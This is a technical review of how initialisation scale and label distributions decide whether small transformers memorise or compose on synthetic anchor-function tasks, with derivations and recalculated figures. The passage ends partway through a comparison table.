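# Memorisation versus compositional reasoning in transformers trained on synthetic sequence tasks

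## What separates memorising from composing in a synthetic task?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts a symbol, usually the next one. When a transformer answers its training examples correctly, it may have memorised each answer, or it may have learned a few simple mappings and how to chain them. The same uncertainty arises when a language model answers a two-hop question, which requires chaining two stored facts through an item that the question doesn't mention.

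Memorising and composing are hard to tell apart in natural text, because nobody can list everything a large model was trained on or write down the exact function it ought to learn. Some researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial sequences whose rule they wrote themselves. *Anchor function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed one family of such tasks and compared it to mice in diabetes research, because both are cheap, quick to study and easy to modify.

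### The network and its training

In a synthetic task, each token in a sequence is a number from a fixed vocabulary, but the network receives it only as a label. The input doesn't indicate that token 57 lies between 56 and 58.

The network first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of adjustable numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. An attention layer then moves information between positions by computing, for each position, a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on the tokens. Next, a feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately. The smallest models in this literature stack two such pairs of layers. At the last position, a linear map turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

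Training adjusts the weights, meaning all the adjustable numbers in the network, in small steps that lower the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ),

where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label yᵢ of example i, and N is the number of examples. The loss is small when the network gives every correct label a probability near one. Initialisation is the choice of random weights from which training starts. Weight decay is a steady pull of the weights towards zero during training, so that a weight shrinks unless the loss keeps pushing it back.

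### Anchor tasks

Anchor tasks copy a pattern from ordinary instructions. In "product of 1, 16, 17" one word names an operation and the numbers are what it acts on. An anchor is a token that stands for an operation, and the key is the token on which the operation acts. (The "key" vectors inside an attention layer are something else.)

*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses four anchors: a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. Each input has nine tokens, made up of a key, two anchors immediately after it and six noise tokens. In the sequence (23, a, b, 43, 46, 74, 54, 44, 72), the key is 23 and the label is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29. The key and its anchors can appear anywhere in the sequence, so the network also has to learn to find them.

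*An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2025) combines a memory problem and a composition problem in one dataset. The keys are the numbers 21 to 120. Tokens 1 to 10 are memory anchors, and tokens 11 to 20 are compositional anchors. Every sequence has nine tokens, including one pair of anchors from the same group.

With compositional anchors, the label is the sum of the key z and the two anchors, z + a₁ + a₂, so key 50 followed by 12 and 17 has the label 79. With memory anchors, there is no rule. The experimenters draw a random label from 21 to 120 for each combination of key and anchors and keep it fixed, so key 50 followed by 3 and 7 might always have the label 88, while key 50 followed by 7 and 3 might have 31. The dataset holds 200,000 sequences divided equally among the anchor pairs, about 1,000 per pair and ten per combination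 of key and pair. Both kinds of sequence look alike, and the same network trains on both in the same run, so any difference in how fast it learns them has to come from the labels.

Yao and colleagues call the additive mapping a "reasoning" mapping. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, call it "inferential", meaning that its labels match the result of applying the two anchors' operations in turn. "Compositional" is a plainer term, since "reasoning" in these papers means only composing learned sub-mappings, without deduction from premises, search or written-out steps.

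### What each solution has to store

The memory part has 100 keys and 10 × 10 ordered anchor pairs, which gives 10,000 labels. Each label is one of 100 equally likely values and takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 66,000 bits. Because the labels are random, no encoding can use fewer bits on average.

The compositional part is nearly as large if the network stores it as a table, since the 98 anchor pairs that occur in training form 9,800 combinations with the 100 keys. The addition rule needs far fewer entries. It takes one value for each of the 100 keys and ten anchors, plus a way to turn each sum back into a token. The possible sums run from 43 to 160, so the solution has about 230 entries in all.

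The two-layer transformer of Yao and colleagues has room to tabulate the additions as well as store the memory table, so lack of space does not force it to find the more compact solution. With embeddings of length 200 and a feed-forward width of 512, it has about 590,000 weights, roughly nine for every bit in the memory table. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a network with more weights than it needs can fit the same data in many ways, and that which solution training reaches depends on the parameterisation, the initialisation and the optimiser.

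There are also solutions between the full table and the single operations. With four anchors, as Zhang and colleagues observed in the 2024 paper, a network can get by with

- four mappings, one for each anchor;
- ten mappings, if it treats (a, b) and (b, a) as the same unit (four doubled pairs and six mixed ones);
- a separate stored answer for every data point.

A network learns sixteen mappings if it treats (a, b) and (b, a) as different pairs, and ten if it treats them as the same. Either way, its solution is pair-level. It handles any key correctly under the pair (a, b), but it has not learned what a or b does alone.

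### What the tests can show

All of these solutions can reach 100% accuracy on the training data, so the experimenter needs new examples to distinguish them. How well this works depends largely on how the new examples differ from the training data.

When Zhang and colleagues introduced anchor functions, they proposed splits that keep every token in the training data and withhold particular arrangements of tokens. They pointed out that training on some key values and testing on others does not work, because the network never learns an encoding for the withheld values and so fails for a reason unrelated to the rule.

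An in-distribution (ID) test uses new examples built from anchor pairs that occurred in training. In Xu and colleagues' version, positions run from 0 to 6, and a key never appears in training at the position equal to its remainder when divided by 9. Key 23 leaves remainder 5, so it appears at every position except 5 in training and only at position 5 in the test. A network that stored whole sequences fails this test, but a lookup table from key and anchor pair to label passes it perfectly if it does not depend on position.

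The ID split in the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues has the same property. The paper's main text describes a split between combinations of anchor pairs and keys, but the procedure in its appendix separates keys from positions. High ID accuracy therefore shows that the network finds the key and anchors wherever they appear and ignores the noise. A pair-level solution, or even a lookup table, could also achieve this accuracy. Another split proposed in 2024, which withholds certain keys for certain anchors, would rule out the lookup table.

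An out-of-distribution (OOD) test withholds whole anchor pairs from training. In the four-anchor task, the withheld pairs are (c, d) and (d, c), but c and d still appear in other training pairs. Yao and colleagues withhold (11, 13) and (13, 11). The test must withhold both orders because addition gives them the same label, so a network that treats mirrored pairs as the same could otherwise answer one from the other. A pair-level solution has no entry for a withheld pair, so to answer correctly the network has to use something it learned about the single anchors.

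How much a network must have learned to answer withheld pairs correctly depends on the task's design. Yao and colleagues withhold two pairs out of 100, and both add 24 to the key, as does the training pair (12, 12). The neighbouring pairs (11, 12) and (12, 13) add 23 and 25. A network whose anchor embeddings lie roughly in numerical order could answer correctly by interpolating between neighbours. The four-anchor task is harder in this respect because its withheld pairs subtract 10, which no training pair does.

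Neither test makes sense for the memory part. The label of an unseen combination is independent of every label in the training data, so no network can predict it better than chance, which is about 1 in 100. Testing familiar combinations amid fresh noise would measure only how well the network ignores noise. Yao and colleagues therefore put all the memory data in the training set. They can compare how quickly the network fits each part, but they can measure generalisation only on the compositional part.

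### The limits of addition

Xu and colleagues apply the second anchor's operation first and Zhang and colleagues apply the first anchor's operation first, but the labels are the same because additions can be carried out in any order. A network can therefore solve such a task by adding three token values at once, and attention already computes weighted sums. In the worked example, the network can reach the correct answer, 29, without ever computing the intermediate result, 28, so the answer is not evidence that it computed 23 + 5 and then added 1.

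A simplified model from Yao and colleagues adds the embeddings of the key and the two anchors before doing anything else, so its output cannot depend on their order. This does not hurt its accuracy on the compositional data, but it severely limits its accuracy on the memory data if the two orders of a pair have separately drawn labels, as the definition of the task implies. Ninety of the 100 memory pairs then have a reversed version that the model cannot distinguish from them, and it can be right on only about half of those sequences. Its accuracy on the memory data could not exceed about 55%, however long it trained, so comparing final accuracies in this model would be unfair to the memory task. The full transformer does not have this problem, because it receives positions.

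Mathematicians use groups, which are sets of reversible operations that can be chained, to describe when order matters. Order doesn't matter in a commutative group, as with addition, but it does in other groups. For example, rotating a triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied how networks compose a sequence of k such operations and described several ways to reach the same answer. A recurrent network, which reads its input one element at a time, can do this in k steps. A network with many layers can combine neighbouring elements in parallel and needs only about log k layers. A two-layer network can combine all the elements at once, but needs a hidden layer whose width grows exponentially with k.

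*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a single pass through a transformer as a circuit of fixed depth. Such a circuit can compute the product of a sequence of any length when the elements come from a commutative group. Addition is commutative, so tasks made of additions never require serial computation, however many anchors the sequence has.

Random permutations make a stricter test. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) uses 16 keys and eight anchors, where each anchor i stands for a random permutation πᵢ of the keys. The label for key k and anchors i and j is πⱼ(πᵢ(k)). Training covers 45 of the 64 ordered anchor pairs, and the OOD test covers the other 19. Swapping the anchors generally changes the label, and the permutations follow no numerical order, so a model cannot interpolate between them. A table of the training data has 45 × 16 = 720 entries and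 the eight permutations together have 128, which is a narrower gap in storage than with addition.

Even here, a correct answer on a withheld pair doesn't show how the network computed it. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) examined whether shallow transformers learn to solve seemingly sequential tasks in parallel. Such shortcuts exist for some groups in which order matters, including the rotations and reflections of a polygon and the permutations of four objects, but the paper's construction does not extend to the permutations of five. The anchor tasks have only two operations in a row, so a network has little need for a shortcut. Researchers have to look at the network's internal activity to find out whether it applies the operations one after the other.

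### Two scales for the initial weights

The size of the initial weights strongly affects which solution a network reaches, and the papers specify it in two ways. Most use an exponent γ, starting the weights of a layer of width d with standard deviation d^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller weights. Yao and colleagues take d to be the output width of each weight matrix, while Xu and colleagues and both papers on the four-anchor task take the input width. Ali uses a multiplier g and starts the weights with standard deviation g/√d, so a larger g means larger weights. Ali's paper writes this multiplier as γ, but it is not the exponent used in the other papers.

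Setting the two expressions equal gives g = d^(1/2 − γ), or γ = 1/2 − ln g / ln d. For Ali's width, d = 64, the values are:

| Exponent γ | Standard deviation | Multiplier g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.287 | 2.30 |
| 0.48 | 0.138 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 0.67 | 0.063 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.036 | 0.29 |

An exponent of γ = 0.5 matches common default settings and corresponds to g = 1 at every width. For other exponents, g depends on the width, so γ = 0.8 corresponds to g = 0.29 at width 64 but g = 0.20 at width 200.

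"Small initialisation" therefore covers rather different settings. Yao and colleagues compare exponents of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and their network learns the compositional part first at 0.8. Ali compares runs at g = 0.5 and g = 1.1, which correspond to exponents of 0.67 and 0.48, so even Ali's run at g = 0.5 starts with larger weights than an exponent of 0.8 would give.

Weight decay coefficients do not carry over directly between papers either. Zhang and colleagues (2025) define weight decay as a penalty on the squared weights, added to the loss. Xu and colleagues shrink the weights directly at each step, including the embeddings, while Ali exempts the embeddings.

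## How do the labels seen with a token differ between the two tasks?

When training starts from very small weights, a transformer gives nearly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary, whatever the input. Each training example then raises the score of its own label and lowers all others, and the examples that contain a token together move its embedding. At this stage, that movement depends mainly on the token's label distribution, which is how often each label occurs among the training sequences that contain the token.

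Yao and colleagues derive an equation for this early movement and use it to explain why their network learns the compositional part of the data first. In their account, all memory anchors occur with the same distribution of labels, so their embeddings move together and the network can't distinguish them. Compositional anchors occur with different labels, so their embeddings separate early. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives a similar result for next-token prediction. After one training step from uniform outputs, the update for each token is its average next-token distribution, weighted by the token's frequency and shifted to sum to zero.

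### The two distributions

Take a memory anchor such as 3. Its labels are random draws from 21 to 120, so in the idealised case

P(Y = i) = 1/100 for i = 21, …, 120,

and zero for any other token. The formula does not depend on the anchor, so it is the same for all ten.

For a compositional anchor s, the label is Y = s + Z + A. Here Z is the key, which is equally likely to be any number from 21 to 120, and A is the other anchor, which is equally likely to be any number from 11 to 20. Therefore

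P(Y = i) = P(Z + A = i − s).

There are 1,000 equally likely combinations of Z and A. One gives the smallest sum, 32, two give 33, and the count rises to ten at 41. It stays at ten up to 131 and then falls back to one at 140. The label distribution is therefore flat, with probability 1/100 per value, except for a short slope at each end, and changing the anchor shifts the distribution without changing its shape. The average key is 70.5 and the average other anchor is 15.5, so the mean label is s + 86.

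| Anchor | Lowest label | Plateau | Highest label | Mean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any memory anchor | 21 | 21–120 | 120 | 70.5 |
| 11 | 43 | 52–142 | 151 | 97 |
| 12 | 44 | 53–143 | 152 | 98 |
| 20 | 52 | 61–151 | 160 | 106 |

Even anchors 11 and 20 have similar label distributions. Every label from 61 to 142 is equally likely under both, and the distributions differ only towards the ends of the label range.

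The formula for compositional anchors requires counting a sequence twice when the same anchor occurs twice in it, because both copies contribute to that anchor's embedding. Otherwise the other anchor would equal s only half as often as it equals any other value. The formula also leaves out the effect of withholding the pairs (11, 13) and (13, 11) from training, which raises the mean label of anchor 11 from 97 to about 97.3 and that of anchor 13 from 99 to 99.5.

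The numbers 21 to 120 also have label distributions, but their signal is weaker because only one of the seven numbers in a nine-token sequence is the key, and half of the sequences belong to the memory task. When the token 50 appears, there is a 1 in 14 chance that it is the key of a compositional sequence, with a label between 72 and 90. Otherwise, the label has no systematic relation to 50.

### Two experiments on the labels alone

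Yao and colleagues tested the importance of label distributions with tasks that involve only memory. In one experiment, they made four groups of memory mappings, with labels drawn at random from 30–49, 30–69, 30–89 and 30–109. Early in training, when accuracy was still low, the network's outputs for each group stayed inside that group's range, so it had learned which labels were possible before it learned which one was correct. If one network learned all four groups, it must have learned each range from the tokens that mark the group. If each group had its own network, the overall label frequencies would have been enough, so the result would be weak evidence about single tokens.

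The other experiment compared two memory tasks. In the first, every combination of key and anchors had a random label from the full range of keys. In the second, the label was a random number within a₁ + a₂ of the key. For example, key 50 with anchors 3 and 7 could have any label from 40 to 60. The network learned the second task much faster.

Both tasks require only memorisation, so structure in the labels can speed up learning even when there is nothing to compose. A fast early fall in the loss on a compositional task is therefore not by itself evidence that the network has begun to compose.

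The comparison is a weaker test of the anchors' label distributions because the second task also differs from the first in other ways. With anchors 1 to 10, the second task allows between 5 and 41 labels per combination instead of 100. Storing a label takes about 4.4 bits on average instead of 6.6, so the network has a smaller table to learn. The labels also depend strongly on the key. For example, key 30 never has a label above 50, and key 90 never has one below 70. By contrast, all ten anchors have the same mean label and differ only in how widely the labels spread around the key. The network may learn the second task faster mostly because of the keys or the smaller table.

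### How far apart the distributions are

The labels seen with a memory anchor are uniformly distributed only when averaged over all the random tables the experimenters could have drawn, and they used just one. Each memory anchor belongs to 19 ordered pairs. With 100 keys per pair, that gives 1,900 random labels, or 2,000 if the pair that repeats the anchor counts twice. Each of the 100 possible labels should occur about 20 times, but by chance some occur 15 times and others 25. Generating more sequences does not make these counts more equal, because the new sequences repeat the same labels with different noise tokens.

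The size of this effect follows from the task's definition. The figures here are a calculation from that definition, and Yao and colleagues did not measure them. A simple measure of the gap between two label distributions P and Q is the Euclidean distance

‖P − Q‖ = √(Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)²).

Sliding the compositional distribution by one place changes 20 of its entries by 0.001 each, ten on each ramp. The distance between neighbouring anchors is therefore 0.001 × √20 ≈ 0.0045. Between anchors 11 and 20, the squared differences add up to 0.00114, so the distance is 0.034.

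If two memory anchors each have n = 2,000 random labels, the expected squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − 1/100)/n = 0.00099, so they are about 0.031 apart. The figure is the same after accounting for the labels that two anchors share and the double weight of repeated anchors.

| Pair of anchors | Distance between label distributions |
|---|---|
| Compositional, 1 apart | 0.0045 |
| Compositional, 3 apart | 0.013 |
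| Compositional, 5 apart | 0.020 |
| Compositional, 9 apart | 0.034 |
| Any two memory anchors | about 0.031 |

Of the 45 pairs of compositional anchors, only the pair 11 and 20 lies further apart than a typical pair of memory anchors. By this measure, the labels seen with memory anchors differ more than those seen with compositional anchors.

The result also holds when measured by loss instead of Euclidean distance. In either task, a network using only the label distribution of one anchor in the sequence could reduce its loss by at most about 0.02, from a starting value of 4.6 or 4.7.

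Withholding two pairs changes the compositional figures only slightly. The gaps between neighbours then range from 0.0027 to 0.0069, and anchors 11 and 20 are 0.033 apart. Random sampling of the keys has a larger effect. With about 1,000 sequences per anchor pair, sampling alone puts two compositional anchors about 0.010 apart, more than twice the systematic gap between neighbours. This noise shrinks as the number of sequences grows, but the accidental differences between memory anchors remain.

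### Order against size

The arrangement of the differences might favour the compositional task, even if their size does not. Moving from anchor 11 to anchor 12 shifts a little probability from the low ramp to the high one, and moving from 12 to 13 does almost the same. The nine steps from 11 to 20 total 0.040 in length, and the straight-line distance between the ends is 0.034, so the ten distributions lie nearly on a line. A single direction accounts for about 93% of the variation among them.

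Memory anchors have no such arrangement. Their ten label distributions differ from one another randomly, so the variation is spread about equally over nine directions. In a typical random table, each direction accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

A shared direction probably helps. A network can separate all ten compositional anchors by strengthening one direction in its embeddings, and networks that start from small weights tend to strengthen a few directions first. Position along that direction also helps predict the label, because a larger anchor means a larger label with any key and any partner. What the network learns about anchor 12 from one partner therefore carries over to the others. By contrast, an accidental excess of the label 57 among the sequences with anchor 3 improves the network's guesses slightly but doesn't help it identify which combinations have that label.

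The embeddings that Yao and colleagues measured are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In their trained networks, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) between compositional anchors fell steadily with numerical distance, while the memory anchors all stayed highly similar. If we subtract the uniform value 1/200 from the label distributions, their cosine similarity is about 0.91 for any two memory anchors. For compositional anchors, it falls from 0.998 for neighbours to 0.88 for the furthest pair. The first push therefore predicts the ordering of the compositional anchors quite well, but it does not predict that memory anchors are harder to tell apart. Something later in training has to amplify the ordered differences more than the accidental ones.

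One way to check would be to balance the random table so that every memory anchor had exactly the same label counts. If the accidental differences don't affect learning, the network should learn the balanced table as quickly as the original.

There is some evidence that accidental differences have an effect. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, studied modular addition, in which sums wrap round as on a clock face, with some of the training labels wrong. The loss on the corrupted examples can fall faster at first than the loss on the clean ones, although the corrupted labels follow no rule. Wang and colleagues attribute this to collisions, where examples that share a token also share a label and so reinforce each other. In a clean sum of two numbers modulo p, the examples that share one number all have different labels, so there are no collisions. Label noise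 creates collisions, and the network can use the uneven label distribution that results. Unordered differences can apparently drive early learning when the clean data have no differences.

### Composition with identical label distributions

In some compositional tasks, such as the random permutations that Ali used, every anchor has the same label distribution. A permutation gives each key a different label, so the 16 keys have 16 different labels under any pair of anchors. Training includes all 16 keys for every pair it uses, so each label occurs with each anchor one time in sixteen. By the account based on label distributions, nothing should separate one anchor from another at the first stage. With suitably timed weight decay, the networks still reached 91% to 93% accuracy on withheld pairs.

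Modular addition over the full data has the same property and can be used to study what replaces the missing signal. In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) compared three addition tasks with anchors 11 to 20. They trained a linear model, which adds the embeddings and maps the sum directly to scores, and a feed-forward network, which applies a nonlinear function between those two steps.

| Task | Labels seen with each anchor | Keys seen with each anchor | Linear model | Feed-forward network |
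|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | Shift with the anchor | Same for all | Fits; ordered embeddings form quickly | Fits; ordered embeddings form quickly |
| Addition with a fixed label range | Same for all | Shift with the anchor | Fits; ordered embeddings form later | Fits; ordered embeddings form later |
| Modular addition | Same for all | Same for all | Does not fit; embeddings align | Fits; ordered embeddings form later |

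In the second task, Yao and Xu chose the keys for each anchor pair so that the labels were always spread evenly from 101 to 140, so larger anchors occur with smaller keys. The average key is 94 for anchor 11 and 85 for anchor 20, and this difference is enough to order the embeddings. The difference in keys affects the embeddings more slowly than a difference in labels would, because it acts only through the network's outputs, which are tiny at first.

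In modular addition, only the combination of label and key distinguishes the anchors. When the label is 120, a sequence with anchor 11 must have a key from 108 to 117, and one with anchor 12 must have a key from 107 to 116. The range of possible keys shifts by one when the anchor increases by one, much as the range of labels does in ordinary addition. A linear model cannot use this information. Its anchor embeddings all came to point in nearly the same direction, as the account based on label distributions predicts, and it failed to fit the data. The feed-forward network learned to use the information after more training.

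These experiments measured how well the models fitted the training data and how they arranged the embeddings, but did not include withheld anchor pairs. They show that ordered embeddings can form even when the label distributions are the same. Ali's permutations provide the evidence that a network can also answer withheld pairs under uniform labels.

Results from Marchetti and colleagues support the same conclusion for groups in general. They show that no linear model can compose a sequence of group elements, and prove that two-layer networks learn the task even when their initial weights are vanishingly small. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why such learning starts slowly for modular addition. The network builds its answer from waves of different frequencies, and each wave grows at a rate proportional to the product of its strengths in the input and output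 layers, which are both close to zero at the start.

*Context Staircase* (2026) arranges these signals by order. The label distribution of a token has order zero, its joint distribution with the label and one other token has order one, and so on. The equation for how the embeddings change includes every order up to a limit set by the sequence length and the form of the nonlinear function. The higher orders take effect later in training.

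The order a task requires depends on details of its design. In Yao and Xu's modular task, order one is enough because the other anchor takes only 10 of the 40 possible values. If it could take all 40, the label and one anchor would no longer narrow down the key, and only the label together with both anchors would do so. Ali's permutations are also the easier case, because a key and a known first anchor leave at most eight of the 16 labels possible, one for each choice of second anchor.

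The same pattern occurs in ordinary multi-digit arithmetic. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) proves that, for sums of four three-digit numbers sampled uniformly, a single input digit gives no information about any digit of the answer except the first. The lower digits become informative only once the carry into the next higher place is known. The study's transformers appear to use the direct signal from the highest digit first and to learn the lower places as they come to represent the carries.

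## Why can a small initialisation learn the compositional task first?

Yao and colleagues trained three transformers on their mixed dataset of memory and compositional sequences. All three had two layers with one attention head per layer, and they differed in their initialisation exponent γ (0.3, 0.5 or 0.8). Training lasted 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), with about 2,000 weight updates per epoch.

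At γ = 0.3, which gives the largest initial weights, the losses on the memory data and on the compositional training data fell at nearly the same rate. The loss on the two withheld anchor pairs hardly changed. A network that stored both sets of training data as tables would behave like this, since the two tables would be nearly the same size.

At γ = 0.8, the losses on the compositional training data and on the withheld pairs both fell well before the memory loss, so the network was improving on pairs it had never seen while it still could not recall the random labels. Yao and colleagues report that the preference for the compositional part grew as the initial weights shrank, with γ = 0.5 giving an intermediate preference.

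With only one network per setting, the experiment can't show how much the result varies between random starts.

### The first push on an embedding

The explanation starts from their simplified model, which has no attention and receives only the key and the two anchors. It computes the scores

f = σ((w_z + w_a + w_b) W₁) W₂,

where w_z, w_a and w_b are the embeddings of the three tokens, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. This network also favoured the compositional part at γ = 0.8, although part of its difficulty with the memory data comes from its blindness to order.

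The derivation treats training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

1. For one example, let y be a vector with a one at the correct label and zeros elsewhere, and let p be the vector of output probabilities. The loss falls fastest when the scores move in the direction y − p.
2. To find the matching change in the embedding of a token s, multiply y − p by W₂ᵀ, then entry by entry by the slope of σ, and then by W₁ᵀ.
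3. If all weights are close to zero, the scores are too, so each of the V tokens in the vocabulary has probability 1/V. The inputs to σ are also close to zero. Yao and colleagues assume that σ is smooth, with σ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero, as the hyperbolic tangent is. The slope then drops out of the formula.
4. Each example that contains s now contributes (y − 1/V) W₂ᵀW₁ᵀ. Averaging over these examples turns y into P_s, the label distribution of s.

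The result is

dw_s/dt = r_s (P_s − 1/V) W₂ᵀW₁ᵀ,

where r_s is the frequency of the token. An embedding therefore moves in proportion to the token's frequency times the difference between its label distribution and a uniform one, after that difference has passed back through the later weights. The other tokens in the sequence affect this movement only through the labels.

The layer widths show how well the assumption of uniform outputs holds at the start. If σ is treated as linear, embeddings of length 200, a hidden layer of 512 and a vocabulary of 200 give the following typical sizes.

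| Exponent γ | Standard deviation of embedding entries | Typical size of a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.0008 |

At γ = 0.8 the outputs are uniform to within about 0.1%. At γ = 0.5 they are still fairly uniform, but the embeddings start five times as long as at 0.8, so the same update changes their directions less. At γ = 0.3 a typical score changes a token's probability by a factor of more than 30, so the equation does not apply.

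### How the anchors separate

For two equally frequent anchors a and b, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(w_a − w_b)/dt = r (P_a − P_b) W₂ᵀW₁ᵀ.

In the idealised case, two memory anchors have the same label distribution, so the right-hand side is zero. The random difference between their initial embeddings stays fixed while their shared component grows, so the two embeddings become nearly parallel. Compositional anchors also receive mostly the same update, but the difference between their updates depends on how far apart the anchors are numerically. Anchor 11 separates only slightly from 12 and much more from 20, so the embeddings spread out in numerical order.

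Yao and colleagues measured this pattern in the simplified network at epochs 50 and 900. They were surprised that the memory task's anchors were the ones whose embeddings stayed alike, because that task requires the network to learn more separate mappings and so should need more varied embeddings. They concluded that the network's main difficulty with the memory task is probably telling its anchors apart.

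The equation does not fully explain that difficulty, because the memory anchors' label distributions differ by chance. The random initial matrices W₁ and W₂ roughly preserve the size of these differences, so the first push alone would leave the memory anchors about as easy to distinguish.

The growth of W₁ and W₂ could favour the compositional anchors. The equation treats these matrices as fixed, but they also grow, fastest along directions that carry a strong signal. The strongest candidate is the line along which the compositional label distributions are ordered. If we define a direction's strength as the square root of the anchors' summed squared deviations along it, the ordered direction has strength 0.035, and the strongest accidental direction typically has strength 0.029, about 18% less. These figures are calculated from the task's definition, not measured.

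A toy calculation shows why the starting size matters. Suppose that the weights along some direction have the same size a in the embeddings, W₁ and W₂. A signal of strength s then makes them grow as

da/dt = s a²,

which is slow at first and then explosive. If two signals start at a = 0.01 and one is 18% weaker, its weights have reached only 0.05 when those of the stronger signal reach 1. If both start at 0.3, the weaker one has reached 0.70 by then. A small start gives a modest advantage time to become a large one.

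The keys probably strengthen the ordered direction further. A larger key also means a larger label, so keys and compositional anchors reinforce the same pattern in the output weights. The keys don't reinforce the accidental pattern of a memory anchor in this way.

The experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Weak signals therefore grow faster than under gradient flow, so the toy calculation probably exaggerates the separation.

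With a large initialisation, the embeddings begin as long random vectors nearly at right angles to one another, and Yao and colleagues found that they remained so at γ = 0.3. From the start, therefore, the network can distinguish every token, which suits a lookup table. But the embeddings have no numerical order, so learning about anchor 12 helps the network little with anchor 13.

### Adding attention

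In the full task, the key and anchors appear among noise tokens. A transformer can use attention to pick them out, but the simplified network cannot.

An attention score is the product of two embeddings and the query and key weight matrices. When all four are small, the scores are tiny. At γ = 0.8, they start at roughly 0.0001, so position i gives itself and each earlier position a weight of almost exactly 1/i, and the first attention layer computes a plain average. At γ = 0.3, the scores start at around 1 and the weights are uneven. Yao and colleagues proved that the initial weights approach 1/i as γ increases, and found that the first layer of their γ = 0.8 network still behaved much like an average on the training sequences.

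For a one-layer transformer that averages in this way, they obtain

dw_s/dt = (r_s/L) (P_s − 1/d) W̃, with W̃ = (W_fᵀ + I)(W_VOᵀ + I).

L is the sequence length, d is the embedding length, and I is the identity matrix. W_f is the product of the two feed-forward matrices, and W_VO is the product of two attention matrices. The identity matrices come from residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. In the experiment, d and the vocabulary size are both 200, so the model can use its output vector directly as scores. When the weights are very small, W̃ is close to the identity, and each embedding gradually becomes a copy of its token's label distribution.

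The trained transformers used layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size, but this model leaves it out. Yao and colleagues state that the omission does not affect their results, but it does affect the approximation. With normalisation just before the final linear map, the initial scores have a typical size of 200^(0.5 − γ), or about 0.2 at γ = 0.8, so the outputs start out less uniform than in the simplified network.

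The value matrix determines what each token contributes to the average. At γ = 0.8, the first layer's value matrix had one singular value far larger than the others, so it mostly transmitted a single direction. That direction closely matched the average embedding of the compositional anchors and was nearly at right angles to that of the memory anchors. Every position after a compositional anchor therefore receives a signal that one has appeared, while memory anchors produce almost no such signal. At γ = 0.3 and 0.5, attention was more complex and favoured neither task.

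Yao and colleagues derive this preference only for a special case, where the memory labels cover the whole vocabulary evenly. P_s − 1/d is then zero for every memory anchor, so the assumption removes the memory signal. In the experiment, the memory labels cover only half of the vocabulary. The vector P_s − 1/d has length 0.071 for an idealised memory anchor and 0.068 for a compositional one, so the signal is slightly stronger for memory anchors. It remains unexplained why the value matrix prefers compositional anchors, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge when they call for a more comprehensive analysis.

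The second attention layer passes the key to the last position, where the network makes its prediction. Before softmax, the attention scores from the last position rise steadily up to the key, dip slightly at the anchors and then drop sharply. In a reconstruction by Yao and colleagues, position embeddings produce the rise, and the tag from the first layer produces the drop. As a result, the last position attends almost entirely to the key and the two anchors. The network needs the anchors as well as the key because the tag mainly indicates that compositional anchors are present, and much less which ones they are.

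The reconstruction proves that suitable weights exist under assumptions about the embeddings, but not that training finds them. It also works only for compositional sequences, because it relies on the tag. Yao and colleagues describe the second layer as serving both tasks, so the network must find the key in a memory sequence some other way. Having to learn this other method could be another reason the memory task takes longer.

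### The Gaussian approximation

Theorem 1 in the paper gives an explicit formula for the embeddings after one large step along the initial gradient. It assumes unlimited data, a bounded number of noise tokens, a learning rate η for which r_sη/L stays bounded, and initial embedding entries no larger than about d^(−γ). Entry j of the embedding of a compositional anchor s is then approximately

C₁ (C₂ exp(−(j − s)²/(2σ²)) − 1/d) + ε,

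where C₁, C₂ and σ are constants and ε is the random initial value. Apart from a relabelling of the entries, each anchor's embedding has a bell-shaped bump centred on the anchor's number. Anchors with nearby numbers have overlapping bumps and so similar embeddings.

The bell shape comes from the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent numbers is roughly normally distributed. A label is the sum of the key and the anchors, so the approximation is meant for sequences with many anchors. The experiment has only two, which makes the distribution a plateau. The key can take 100 values and each anchor only ten, so matching the key's variance would take about 100 other anchors.

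The theorem bounds the error in the inner products between embeddings by a constant times

d^(1−γ) (q^(−1/2) + d^(−γ)),

where q is the number of anchors. For the experiment's values of d = 200, γ = 0.8 and q = 2, this expression is about 2. The inner products of the vectors P_s − 1/d are only about 0.005, so the bound guarantees nothing at this scale. For γ below 1, it also gets worse as the network gets wider, unless the number of anchors increases too.

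To compare the formula with trained embeddings, Yao and colleagues used the bump exp(−(j − s)²/12), which has a standard deviation of about 2.4. The labels seen with a compositional anchor have a standard deviation of about 29. The choice makes a large difference to the predicted cosine similarities:

| Distance between anchors | From the actual label distributions | From the narrow bump |
|---|---|---|
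| 1 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
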